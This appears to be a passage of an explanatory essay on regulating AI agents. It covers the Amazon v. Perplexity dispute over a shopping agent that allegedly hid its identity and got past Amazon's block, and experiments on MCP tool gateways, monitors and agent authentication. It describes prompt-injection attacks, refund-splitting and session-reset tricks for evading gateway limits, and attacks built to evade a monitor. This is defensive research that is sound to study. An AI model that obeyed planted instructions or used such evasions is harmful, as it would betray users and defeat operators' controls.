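The best-known example is Operation Choke Point, which the US Department of Justice began in 2013. Prosecutors sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment processors in search of firms that knowingly handled fraudsters' payments. One North Carolina bank agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle such a case. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of merchant types associated with higher risk. The list included both illegal businesses, such as Ponzi schemes, and lawful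 ones, such as payday lenders and ammunition sellers.

Lawful businesses complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble with regulators. The FDIC withdrew its list of high-risk merchant categories in 2014, and the Justice Department declared Operation Choke Point over in 2017. How far officials meant to target lawful trades remains disputed. The FDIC's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the Justice Department's operation. But a bank that earns little from a merchant may drop it without a direct order. An official list of "high-risk agents" could likewise lead banks to drop lawful customers, even if the accompanying guidance told banks to judge each customer individually.

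On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking that mentions Operation Choke Point. It directs federal bank regulators to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will damage a bank's public image. Regulators must also look for institutions that have denied service because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business activities, and penalise them where the law allows. Under the order, banks should base decisions on individual, objective assessments of risk.

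In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that would write the ban on reputation risk into their regulations. That December the Comptroller's office published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had all at some point made inappropriate distinctions between lawful businesses, for example by restricting services to oil companies, gun makers or adult entertainment.

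The order does not give an AI agent a right to a bank account. But a bank might find it harder to defend refusing every payment started by an agent if it had no evidence that these payments were riskier and the refusal shut out lawful businesses. The order has less effect on private pressure. Card networks still have their own rules against sales that could damage their brands, and campaigners may still write to them. Denton's proposed power to deny agents service in an emergency would be easier to defend if a legislature defined the emergency and provided for an appeal, rather than leaving officials to contact banks informally.

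### The freedom to refuse

A private US company can generally choose its customers, unless it discriminates on a prohibited ground such as race, violates competition law or breaches a contract. Section 230 also protects firms that supply filters. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that a security company was immune when its software blocked another company's programs as unwanted. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court said that this immunity does not cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. A tool gateway that blocks a suspicious MCP server could probably rely on *Zango*, but *Enigma* might limit that protection if the gateway's owner also sells a rival server.

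A legislature can limit this freedom, as the EU has done for payments. Since 2018, banks in the EU have had to let licensed payment firms access a customer's account if the customer agrees. The payment firm must identify itself to the bank each time. The bank may refuse only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. US law has no similar rule for shopping agents, and Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about whether Amazon had to admit Perplexity's agent and whether the agent had to identify itself.

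### Amazon and the undeclared shopper

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser, to the public in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a website at the user's request. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Ninth Circuit's opinion, recounts that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its online shop. The Assistant shopped there anyway. A browser normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when a user had activated the Assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

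According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon still put up a technical barrier to block the Assistant on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to evade the block.

In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop. It complained that Comet did not let customers add products to deliveries already on the way, which can save time and reduce shipments. It also said that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued in November, arguing that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and, according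 to CX Dive, accused Amazon of not believing in customers' right to have "an assistant or an employee" act for them.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law from the 1980s against computer hacking, and on a similar California statute. Under the federal law, it had to show five things:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do.
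3. It thereby obtained information.
4. The information came from a protected computer, which includes nearly any computer used in interstate commerce.
5. The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the case. Chesney thought the question was close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), but found that Amazon was likely to win. The Assistant had customers' permission to use their accounts but did not have Amazon's. Amazon had also spent well over $5,000, mostly in staff time, on detecting and blocking Comet.

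The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. It also required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took practical effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal.

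### Whose computer made the request

The appeal turned on the first item in the list. Perplexity argued that it had never accessed Amazon's computers because none of its own computers had contacted them. When a user asks the Assistant to buy something, the following happens:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends it to that computer.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
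3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send instructions back.
4. The browser carries them out, for example by pressing a button, and Amazon receives another request from the user's computer.

Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card details at checkout, and argued that the software has no intentions apart from the user's.

Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so its actions on the site are Perplexity's. Safari displays pages and fills in forms, while the Assistant decides where to go and what to press. Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant behaves like "an efficient human shopper". Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), also from the Ninth Circuit. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks and, with its users' consent, caused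 promotional messages to go out through Facebook. The court held Power Ventures liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith, who had also written the majority opinion in *Perfect 10 v. Visa*, wrote that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The federal law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the Assistant is a tool, not a person. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, on their own, amount to entering Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* did not settle the question because the court there had assumed that the company gained access and had mostly discussed authorisation.

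The panel also had reason to read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cautiously, because it is mainly a criminal law and courts must resolve real ambiguity in such laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers illegally, a customer who asked it to buy something might have been guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this. They read the California law the same way, although it defines access more broadly.

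The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. Amazon's claim that the Assistant might choose a worse price or delivery option was rather abstract, and by Perplexity's account, Amazon's own security expert could not reproduce all the alleged risks. The panel added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the decision. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* considers access through the user's computer critical, and expects agents without it to face greater legal risk. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) likewise says the outcome may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the website. Many agents run on their developer's servers. If one of these logs in to Amazon with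 a customer's password, the request comes from the developer's computer, which makes the situation much closer to *Power Ventures*.

The opinion also relies on the idea that a user who gives an instruction is the one who acts, and this could extend to agents on remote servers. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, draws a comparison with a case about Cablevision's remote video recorders. The court decided that customers made the copies when they pressed the button, even though Cablevision ran the recording service. Goldman also cites Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. RMG appears to have passed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an AI company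 does for its users, and to reach inconsistent results because nobody yet knows where to draw the line between the user's actions and the company's.

For now, a developer's legal position could depend on where the browser runs, even when the same model makes the same purchase. Anti-hacking law is therefore a poor basis for governing agents, because the harm to a seller or another customer does not depend on which machine sent the request, and a developer can reduce its own legal risk by moving the browser onto the user's machine.

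The ruling also gives little guidance on agents with more freedom. A Comet user asks for an item on Amazon and the Assistant looks for it there, whereas in Kolt's example a user tells an agent to make $1 million and leaves the rest to the software. It would be harder to say that this user "accessed" a website that the agent chose weeks later without telling anyone. The panel left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one accessing the site.

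### What Amazon can still do

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case then went back to the district court. The appeal concerned only the temporary order, so the final outcome is still open.

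Contract law looks more promising for Amazon. Its conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, and the panel said in a footnote that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its user terms. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit twice ruled that LinkedIn probably could not use the anti-hacking law to stop the data company hiQ from copying public profiles. But in 2022 the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

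Amazon must still show that a contract binds Perplexity. Amazon's customers agreed to its conditions, but Perplexity may not have agreed to them for each purchase. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not stop a company from collecting public data while logged out. Comet works while logged in, which helps Amazon, but it uses customers' accounts rather than Perplexity's. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity wrongfully induces customers to break their agreements. It could sue those customers or close their accounts, though few retailers would want to do that.

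In California, a claim for trespass to computers also requires that the defendant damaged the computers or impaired the way they worked. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff, because the emails had done neither. An agent buying a pair of shoes creates about as much traffic as a person does, so it would probably not meet this test, but millions of agents comparing prices all day might.

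According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the panel based its decision on how the court record described those servers and said that different facts might change the result.

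Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had accepted. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Meta had also declined Amazon's request to exclude its shop from the service. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

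Amazon needed no court order to block Perplexity's agent. The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity had probably not broken an anti-hacking law, but it did not give agents a right to enter websites. A website may still try to recognise and block them. Amazon has, however, lost for now a federal anti-hacking claim against a developer whose agent gets past the block through a user's computer. Congress has provided such a remedy in at least one trade, with a 2016 law that makes it illegal to get round the security measures ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits for large public events.

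Amazon's strongest argument is that a business should be able to decide which services sell its goods. It compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should operate openly and respect a restaurant's wish not to take part. Concealment also makes ordinary security work harder, because a website that cannot tell an agent from the customer using it cannot set different limits for the agent or warn the customer about a known flaw. Goldman takes this interest seriously, since Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and websites need some power to keep out hostile software, but expects websites to claim more power than they need.

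Perplexity's best reply is that the account and the purchase belong to the customer, who may use any software to help. In its appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its own AI tools and its chance to "bombard" shoppers with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group that supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the ruling because a broad anti-hacking law could make criminals of journalists and researchers, who also use automated tools to study platforms, often against the platforms' wishes.

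These arguments conflict more over whether a shop must admit agents than over whether agents must identify themselves. A rule could require an agent to identify itself and still forbid a dominant shop from refusing it without a good reason. European law does much the same for payment firms and banks. Under current US law, labeling an agent honestly makes it easier to block, while a developer that disguises its agent has so far avoided an injunction.

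## What experiments show about tool gateways

The main experiments on tool gateways test the case where a company runs a gateway for its own agents and can send every tool call through it. This is easier than Amazon's situation, because Amazon has to recognise Perplexity's shopping agent before it can block it, and Perplexity can make that difficult. The experiments set coverage at 100% and substitution at zero in the formula for harm prevented, so their results are evidence only about detection.

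### How a gateway enforces a rule

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a standard way to control which servers an agent may use. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which presents a system for authorising individual tool calls, points out that this standard does not cover the intent behind a call, the origin of the values in it or forbidden combinations of calls. A gateway can add some of these checks. It typically handles a call in five steps:

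1. The agent presents a credential, usually a signed token that identifies the user or role it acts for.
2. The agent asks which tools are available, and the gateway lists only those that its rules could permit for that role.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes a call. The gateway checks the call against the rules again, now including the values in it, such as an amount or a recipient.
4. The gateway forwards the call to the server that runs the tool, or refuses it and returns an error.
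5. The gateway logs the decision.

Filtering the list of tools is not enough, because a prompt injection can make a model name a tool that was never on the list. Some limits also depend on values that don't exist until the model has written the call.

AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* describes how this works in a gateway from Amazon's cloud computing business. AgentCore lists a tool if its rules would permit at least some calls to it. An agent limited to small refunds therefore sees the refund tool and is blocked only when it tries to exceed the limit. The rules apply only to tools, and AgentCore always lets through the documents and ready-made prompts that MCP servers can also supply. It could therefore block a harmful call but still deliver the text that caused it.

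### A refund limit in practice

The example in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* has one tool, which refunds customers, and one rule, which permits refunds of less than $1,000. AgentCore blocks any call that no rule permits, and any call that a rule forbids, even if another rule permits it.

Suppose the agent calls the refund tool to refund $500. The gateway finds the rule for that tool and checks the amount. Since $500 is below the $1,000 limit and no other rule forbids the call, the gateway forwards it and the refund program pays the customer.

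If the agent asks to refund $2,000, no rule permits the call, so the gateway returns an error with the reason and never contacts the refund program. The model receives this error like any other result. It might then tell the customer that a person has to approve the refund, or try something else.

The tutorial accepts calls from anyone, to keep the example simple. Another AWS example permits only refunds of less than $500, from a caller whose credential carries the username "refund-agent". According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a basic rule works from the caller's identity and the values in the current call. Such a rule cannot account for whether the customer returned the goods. Under the $1,000 rule, an agent could also split a $2,000 refund into two of $999 and one of $2, and all three would go through.

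Newer rules can deal with the splitting. InfoQ (2026) reported in August on Dogwood, a policy language that lets a rule take earlier tool calls into account. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that forbids any transfer that would bring the total within five minutes to 3,000 or more, so two transfers of 1,000 go through and a third fails. Another rule permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour, which stops a model from sending money to an account number it made up.

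These rules count calls within one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a determined caller can reset the count by starting a new session. A company that writes both the agent and the rules can prevent this by generating the identifier in code that the model cannot change, but this isn't possible when somebody else runs the agent.

### Permissions in the prompt or in the gateway

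A company could skip the gateway and just tell the model which tools to use. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested how well that works, using a registry of 507 tools for real services such as payments, messaging and software development. Each tool was labelled by type. A relay called a governed proxy read the agent's role from its token, removed every tool whose type wasn't permitted for that role from the list, and checked each call again when the agent made it.

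Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some requested the forbidden action openly, and others only implied it. Some included a claim of special authority, and the rest began with a harmless request that led up to a forbidden one. The models had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from, depending on the task. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

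| Model | All tools listed, no instructions | All tools listed, with instructions naming the permitted ones | Proxy removes forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model cannot choose a tool not on its list, and the proxy would refuse the call if it named one anyway. The uneven effect of the instructions is more informative. They nearly solved the problem for Llama but barely helped Qwen, a model of about the same size. Claims of authority were especially effective without instructions, leading Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks.

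The other percentages probably overstate how often agents would misbehave in practice, because the test forced the models to choose a tool every time. Uppala also ran a test in which the models could decline. Haiku called no tool for 99% of the harmless requests that no permitted tool could fulfil, even when only instructions restricted it. But it also completed fewer than a fifth of the requests it was allowed to fulfil, so it seems to have avoided tools in general. Qwen declined only 35% of the impossible requests when restricted by instructions alone, and 86% when the proxy had removed the forbidden tools.

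The proxy refused no permitted calls in that test, but the shorter tool list changed which tools the models picked. As a result, Llama's success rate on permitted requests rose from 77.9% with instructions alone to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%.

Filtering the list took a median of 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, whereas a model typically needs at least half a second to respond. Naming the permitted tools in the prompt can add more overhead. Uppala estimates that a list for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) to every request.

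The guarantee covers only the boundary between roles. If someone tricks a payments agent into refunding a fraudster, Uppala's test would not count that as a failure, because the agent is allowed to use the refund tool. The proxy also relies on trustworthy tokens, an accurate registry and its own software not being compromised. It does not protect against an agent that passes the job to another agent with wider permissions.

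### Listing every tool or revealing tools on demand

The way a gateway presents tools can affect how easily attackers mislead agents, even before a company writes any rules. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven widely used gateways in their default settings. Four, including AgentCore, give the model a full list of tools at the start. The other three give it a few search tools, which it uses to find the tools it needs as it works.

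The benchmark has 524 tasks. Most of the results come from 450 of them, set in simulated customer management, finance and travel systems. One third are ordinary tasks, and in another third the user asks for something malicious. In the remaining third, the user's request is harmless but an attacker has planted instructions where the agent will come across them. After each task, a program checks the system to determine whether the agent completed the task or carried out the attack.

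To imitate a large company, Zheng and colleagues also added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools, drawn from a pool of 11,118 on 251 real MCP servers. These returned an error if an agent called them. The next table gives the averages without the extra tools. OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenClaw are programs for running agents.

| Agent | How gateways present tools | Ordinary tasks completed | Malicious user requests that succeeded | Planted instructions that succeeded |
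|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with Agents SDK | Full list | 87.2% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with Agents SDK | On demand | 85.1% | 44.7% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with Agents SDK | Full list | 75.3% | 76.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with Agents SDK | On demand | 47.5% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | Full list | 86.7% | 49.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | On demand | 71.8% | 39.8% | 15.6% |

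The results for GPT-5.4 are the most useful because the agent did its ordinary work about equally well with both types of gateway. Revealing tools on demand cut the success rate of planted instructions by about a third. It didn't change the success rate of malicious user requests, which reach the model without going through the gateway.

Planted instructions arrived by two routes, and the gateways affected only one of them. In 102 of the 150 tasks, the attacker had tampered with the tools the gateway offered. A model reads tool descriptions when deciding which tool to use. A gateway that lists every tool shows the model the attacker's text on every turn, while an on-demand gateway shows it only if the agent's search returns that tool. With GPT-5.4, attacks through tools succeeded about 54% of the time with full lists and 31% with on-demand gateways.

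In the other 48 tasks, the instructions were in the material the agent worked with, such as a web page or a customer record. The agent had to read that material to do its job, and both types of gateway delivered it unchanged. The averages for the two types were within about three points of each other, and the published figures imply that roughly a third of these attacks succeeded. A gateway would have to inspect the material to do better.

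Protection also varied widely among the three on-demand gateways. Attacks through tools succeeded about 20% of the time with Bifrost, 33% with Strata and 41% with Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions to save tokens, which happened to cut off the malicious text. Attackers who knew this could probably adapt.

The low attack rates for GPT-5.1 with the Agents SDK and on-demand gateways are poor evidence of security. This agent was bad at searching for tools, so it often failed at whatever it tried, including the attacks. With Enkrypt, it carried out 11.3% of planted instructions but completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks. Malicious user requests also succeeded much less often with the on-demand gateways, although the way a gateway presents tools should not affect their success rate.

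Zheng and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so each gateway's percentages come from 150 attempts. Chance could move an attack rate by up to about eight points in either direction. The two-point difference in ordinary tasks for GPT-5.4 could easily be noise. The 16-point difference in planted instructions is harder to attribute to chance, especially since all three agents showed a gap in the same direction.

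Searching for tools takes extra steps, so the on-demand gateways were slower at first, averaging 30.1 seconds a task with GPT-5.4, compared with 20.8 for full tool lists. With 1,500 irrelevant tools added, the gateways were faster, at 38.7 seconds compared with 64.1. By then, the full lists were so long that the model had to process 233,300 tokens on each turn, compared with 12,600 with the gateways. A company with hundreds of tools may therefore choose an on-demand gateway to save money and also get the security benefit.

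### Checking who sent a message

An agent connected to several MCP servers also has to trust that each is what it claims to be. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, found that under the original version of MCP, servers described their own capabilities and nothing verified them. Output from one server could also lead the agent to misuse another. Maloyan and Namiot proposed AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol with four main protections:

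- A trusted authority, such as a large platform company, signs a certificate listing what a server may do.
- Each message carries a code made with a secret key, a time and a number used only once, so the client can detect forged or repeated messages.
- The client labels requests that come from a server, so that they cannot pass for the user's own words.
- The user has to approve any flow of data from one server to another.

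Maloyan and Namiot tested 847 attack scenarios on five servers, using three models from 2024. The attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time when the agent called its tools directly, 52.8% when it used MCP, and 12.4% when it used MCP with the AttestMCP extension. AttestMCP added a median of 2.4 milliseconds per message, or 8.3 if the client had not already checked the server's certificate.

The defense worked best against attacks that spread from one server to another, reducing their success rate from 61.3% to 8.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious text in content that an honest server had retrieved. A signature can prove which server sent a document, but the document may still contain a prompt injection.

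It is unclear how much the protection reduces the work agents complete. In a separate comparison, agents completed 94.2% of tasks when data could flow freely between servers. Requiring the user's permission first reduced this to 87.4%, and 31.7% of attacks between servers still succeeded. Banning the flow altogether cut the attack success rate to 8.7% but task completion to 61.8%. AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet Maloyan and Namiot report the same 8.7% for it as for a complete ban. Its other protections may explain why AttestMCP does better than asking alone. If they don't, achieving the low attack rate could mean that agents complete about a third fewer tasks.

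The tests also assumed that users read each approval request carefully, and included no attackers trying to bypass AttestMCP itself. A certificate does not stop its holder from behaving badly later. If few servers adopt the extension, users will have to accept unsigned servers to get anything done.

MCP has changed since these tests. Without AttestMCP, the most successful type of attack worked 67.2% of the time. It used sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the client's model. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the July 2026 revision of MCP included a proposal to phase out sampling.

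### Checking what a call contains

A rule can also restrict the values in a call. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system with such rules for running agents on rented computers without having to trust the computers' owner. Hardware encryption keeps the owner from reading the agents' data. Each agent runs in its own compartment, and its tool calls and messages to other agents must pass through a policy engine that the agent cannot alter. The rules can restrict which servers and tools an agent uses, what values it sends and how many calls it makes, or require the user's approval. Omega also keeps a log that shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

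The researchers adapted an existing set of security tests to five kinds of attack, including sending private data to an outsider, reading forbidden files and repeating a purchase. For each kind, they combined 20 user requests with malicious instructions and averaged the results over ten runs. The attacks succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time without Omega's rules, and none succeeded with them.

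That result depends heavily on Bodea and colleagues having designed both the attacks and the rule that would stop each one. The experiment shows that Omega reliably applies a suitable rule, but not that a company would think of the rule before an attack. Omega stopped the repeated purchases by limiting the agent to one purchase. The same rule would block a customer who wanted two of something, because the purchases look the same whether the customer or an attacker asked for them.

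The fifth kind of attack altered the details of an action, such as a money transfer. The zero result for this attack also depends on the user, because Omega asked the user for confirmation and Bodea and colleagues counted that as preventing the attack.

Stopping an attack did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, made the correct tool call 99% of the time without malicious instructions and 71.2% of the time with them. Omega's rules raised the latter figure to 81%, because the model sometimes corrected its call after receiving an error message. The attacker still disrupted nearly a fifth of the work, but achieved nothing else.

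A check took 39.8 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time the model needed to respond. Bodea and colleagues tested a version that did not yet have the hardware barrier between agents and the policy engine, but they estimated that the barrier would add very little delay.

Rules about values work only if somebody can predict what a call will do. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes another rule-based filter, which stopped 572 calls for lack of authorisation on simulated customer service tasks. Of these, 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation, and 268 concerned something the customer did not own; some calls fell into both groups.

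In a separate set of attack tests, 13% of the calls LEANGUARD stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as a general tool for running commands on a computer. It refuses such calls outright. A programming agent may need such a tool all day, so its owner might have to choose between a filter that blocks most of the agent's work and one that allows calls whose effects it cannot model.

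### When every call is permitted

An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden call. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then emails to the auditor. The agent was allowed to read the invoices, write a report and email the auditor, so a gateway that judges each call separately would permit every step.

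To catch this, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file. Before the agent sends a file, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's original restrictions. If the history is incomplete, the monitor reports that it cannot determine whether sending the file would violate those restrictions.

They tested it at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. It caught 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in the call itself and 69 of the 80 (86%) that depended on earlier steps. When they removed its memory of earlier steps, it caught only 16 of those 80 (20%). Each check took about 24 milliseconds.

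The researchers also had the monitor block calls while two small models, from Meta and Alibaba, did tasks containing attacks. Unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. The monitor also stopped some legitimate work, so each model completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

This is good evidence that a gateway can do more than check calls one at a time, but the monitor had the advantage of a complete and trustworthy record. When Hossain and colleagues hid part of the record, the monitor caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and refusing every uncertain case cut completion of harmless tasks to 77%. Attacks designed to evade the monitor reduced its detection rate to 75%.

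The base-rate problem applies here too. The monitor raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases, or about 4%. With 100 harmful actions in a million, as in the earlier example, it would raise about 89 correct alarms and 41,700 false ones. The real number of false alarms might be much lower, because the researchers matched the harmless cases to the attacks and most everyday actions would look less suspicious.

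People are a weak safeguard for cases that software cannot decide. In the same study, 80 volunteers decided whether to approve agents' actions, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval request, with a short description of the next action, approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Those who saw the user's restrictions, the relevant history and a plain statement of the consequence approved 24%. They took about twice as long, with a median of 33 seconds. They also rejected 14% of the harmless actions, compared with 8% for volunteers who saw the ordinary request.

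The volunteers expected to find problems, but an employee who approves hundreds of harmless actions for each bad one would probably pay less attention. This weakens the results for both Omega and AttestMCP, which rely on the user's approval for some of their protection.

### From a company's own agents to other people's

The best-supported result from these experiments is that a gateway can reliably enforce a fixed permission, adding only a tiny delay compared with the model's own. Outside companies can do the same within their own services. For example, a bank can cap an agent's payments and an API platform can withhold a tool, although the agent's owner may use another provider.

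Judging the purpose of a permitted call is much harder for an outside company. A bank, for example, usually does not know what the user told the agent or what the agent did elsewhere before the payment. Unlike these gateways, though, it may know the customer's history and recognise a fraud pattern from thousands of other accounts.

Hossain and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much those two gaps could matter. Their monitor caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When it could not compare actions with the user's restrictions, it caught 30, and its false alarms tripled. Without its memory of earlier steps, it caught 16.

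## How content delivery networks and API platforms identify, admit and refuse agents

A company can set rules for an agent without seeing the user's instructions if it knows whose agent it is. API platforms learn this by requiring developers to open accounts. Public websites usually let anyone in, so they and their content delivery networks (CDNs) have relied on clues that are easy to fake or that many agents share. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for bots and agents to sign their web requests cryptographically, gives honest operators a better way to identify themselves but does not expose dishonest ones.

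### Why names and addresses fail

The simplest clue to an agent's identity is the name in its user-agent string, but any other program can copy that name. The string can also be a problem for honest agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, describes an agent that works through the Chromium browser. The agent may have to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even though its operator may want websites to distinguish it from a person using that browser.

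IP addresses are harder to fake, but they identify computers rather than agents. Developers usually rent computers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and can give them to another customer later. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from previous use. A developer could instead agree on a password with each website, but that is impractical for an agent that might visit any site.

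### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of linked keys. The operator signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The process has five steps:

1. The agent's operator creates the two keys.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed place on a website it controls.
3. The agent's software signs each request it sends, and adds the directory's address and an expiry time.
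4. The website, or the CDN in front of it, gets the public key from the directory and checks the signature and the time. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
5. The website applies its own policy, which may be to admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or refuse it.

Suppose an agent run from the invented address agent.example asks a hotel's website for its list of rooms at noon, Greenwich time, on 5 December 2026. Its request would include these parts, with the long codes shortened:

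| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Host: hotel.example` | The website the agent is visiting |
| `Signature-Agent: a="https://agent.example"` | Where to find the operator's public keys |
| `Signature-Input: a=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="a")` | The signature covers the hotel's web address and the line above |
| `created=1796472000` | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
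| `expires=1796472060` | The signature stops being valid a minute later |
| `keyid="p3Xk…"` | Which of the operator's keys to use |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The signature is for this purpose and no other |
| `Signature: a=:Jd81…:` | The signature itself |

This signature covers the hotel's address but not the page. Anyone who copied the request could therefore use its signature to request any other page on the hotel's site until the signature expired. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check whether a signature has been used before. An operator can also sign the page's address, so that a copied signature works for fewer requests.

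A stolen private key is a bigger problem because the standard has no way to revoke one. The operator can delete the matching public key from its directory, but websites will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the directory. The sample directory in the draft lets websites keep a copy for a day, so a thief could impersonate the agent for up to a day after the deletion.

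Cloudflare accepts signatures only from operators that have registered their keys with it. If a signature check fails, Cloudflare falls back on older ways of identifying bots instead of automatically blocking the request, according to its *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025). An impostor with a bad signature is therefore treated much like a bot with no signature.

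### What a valid signature proves

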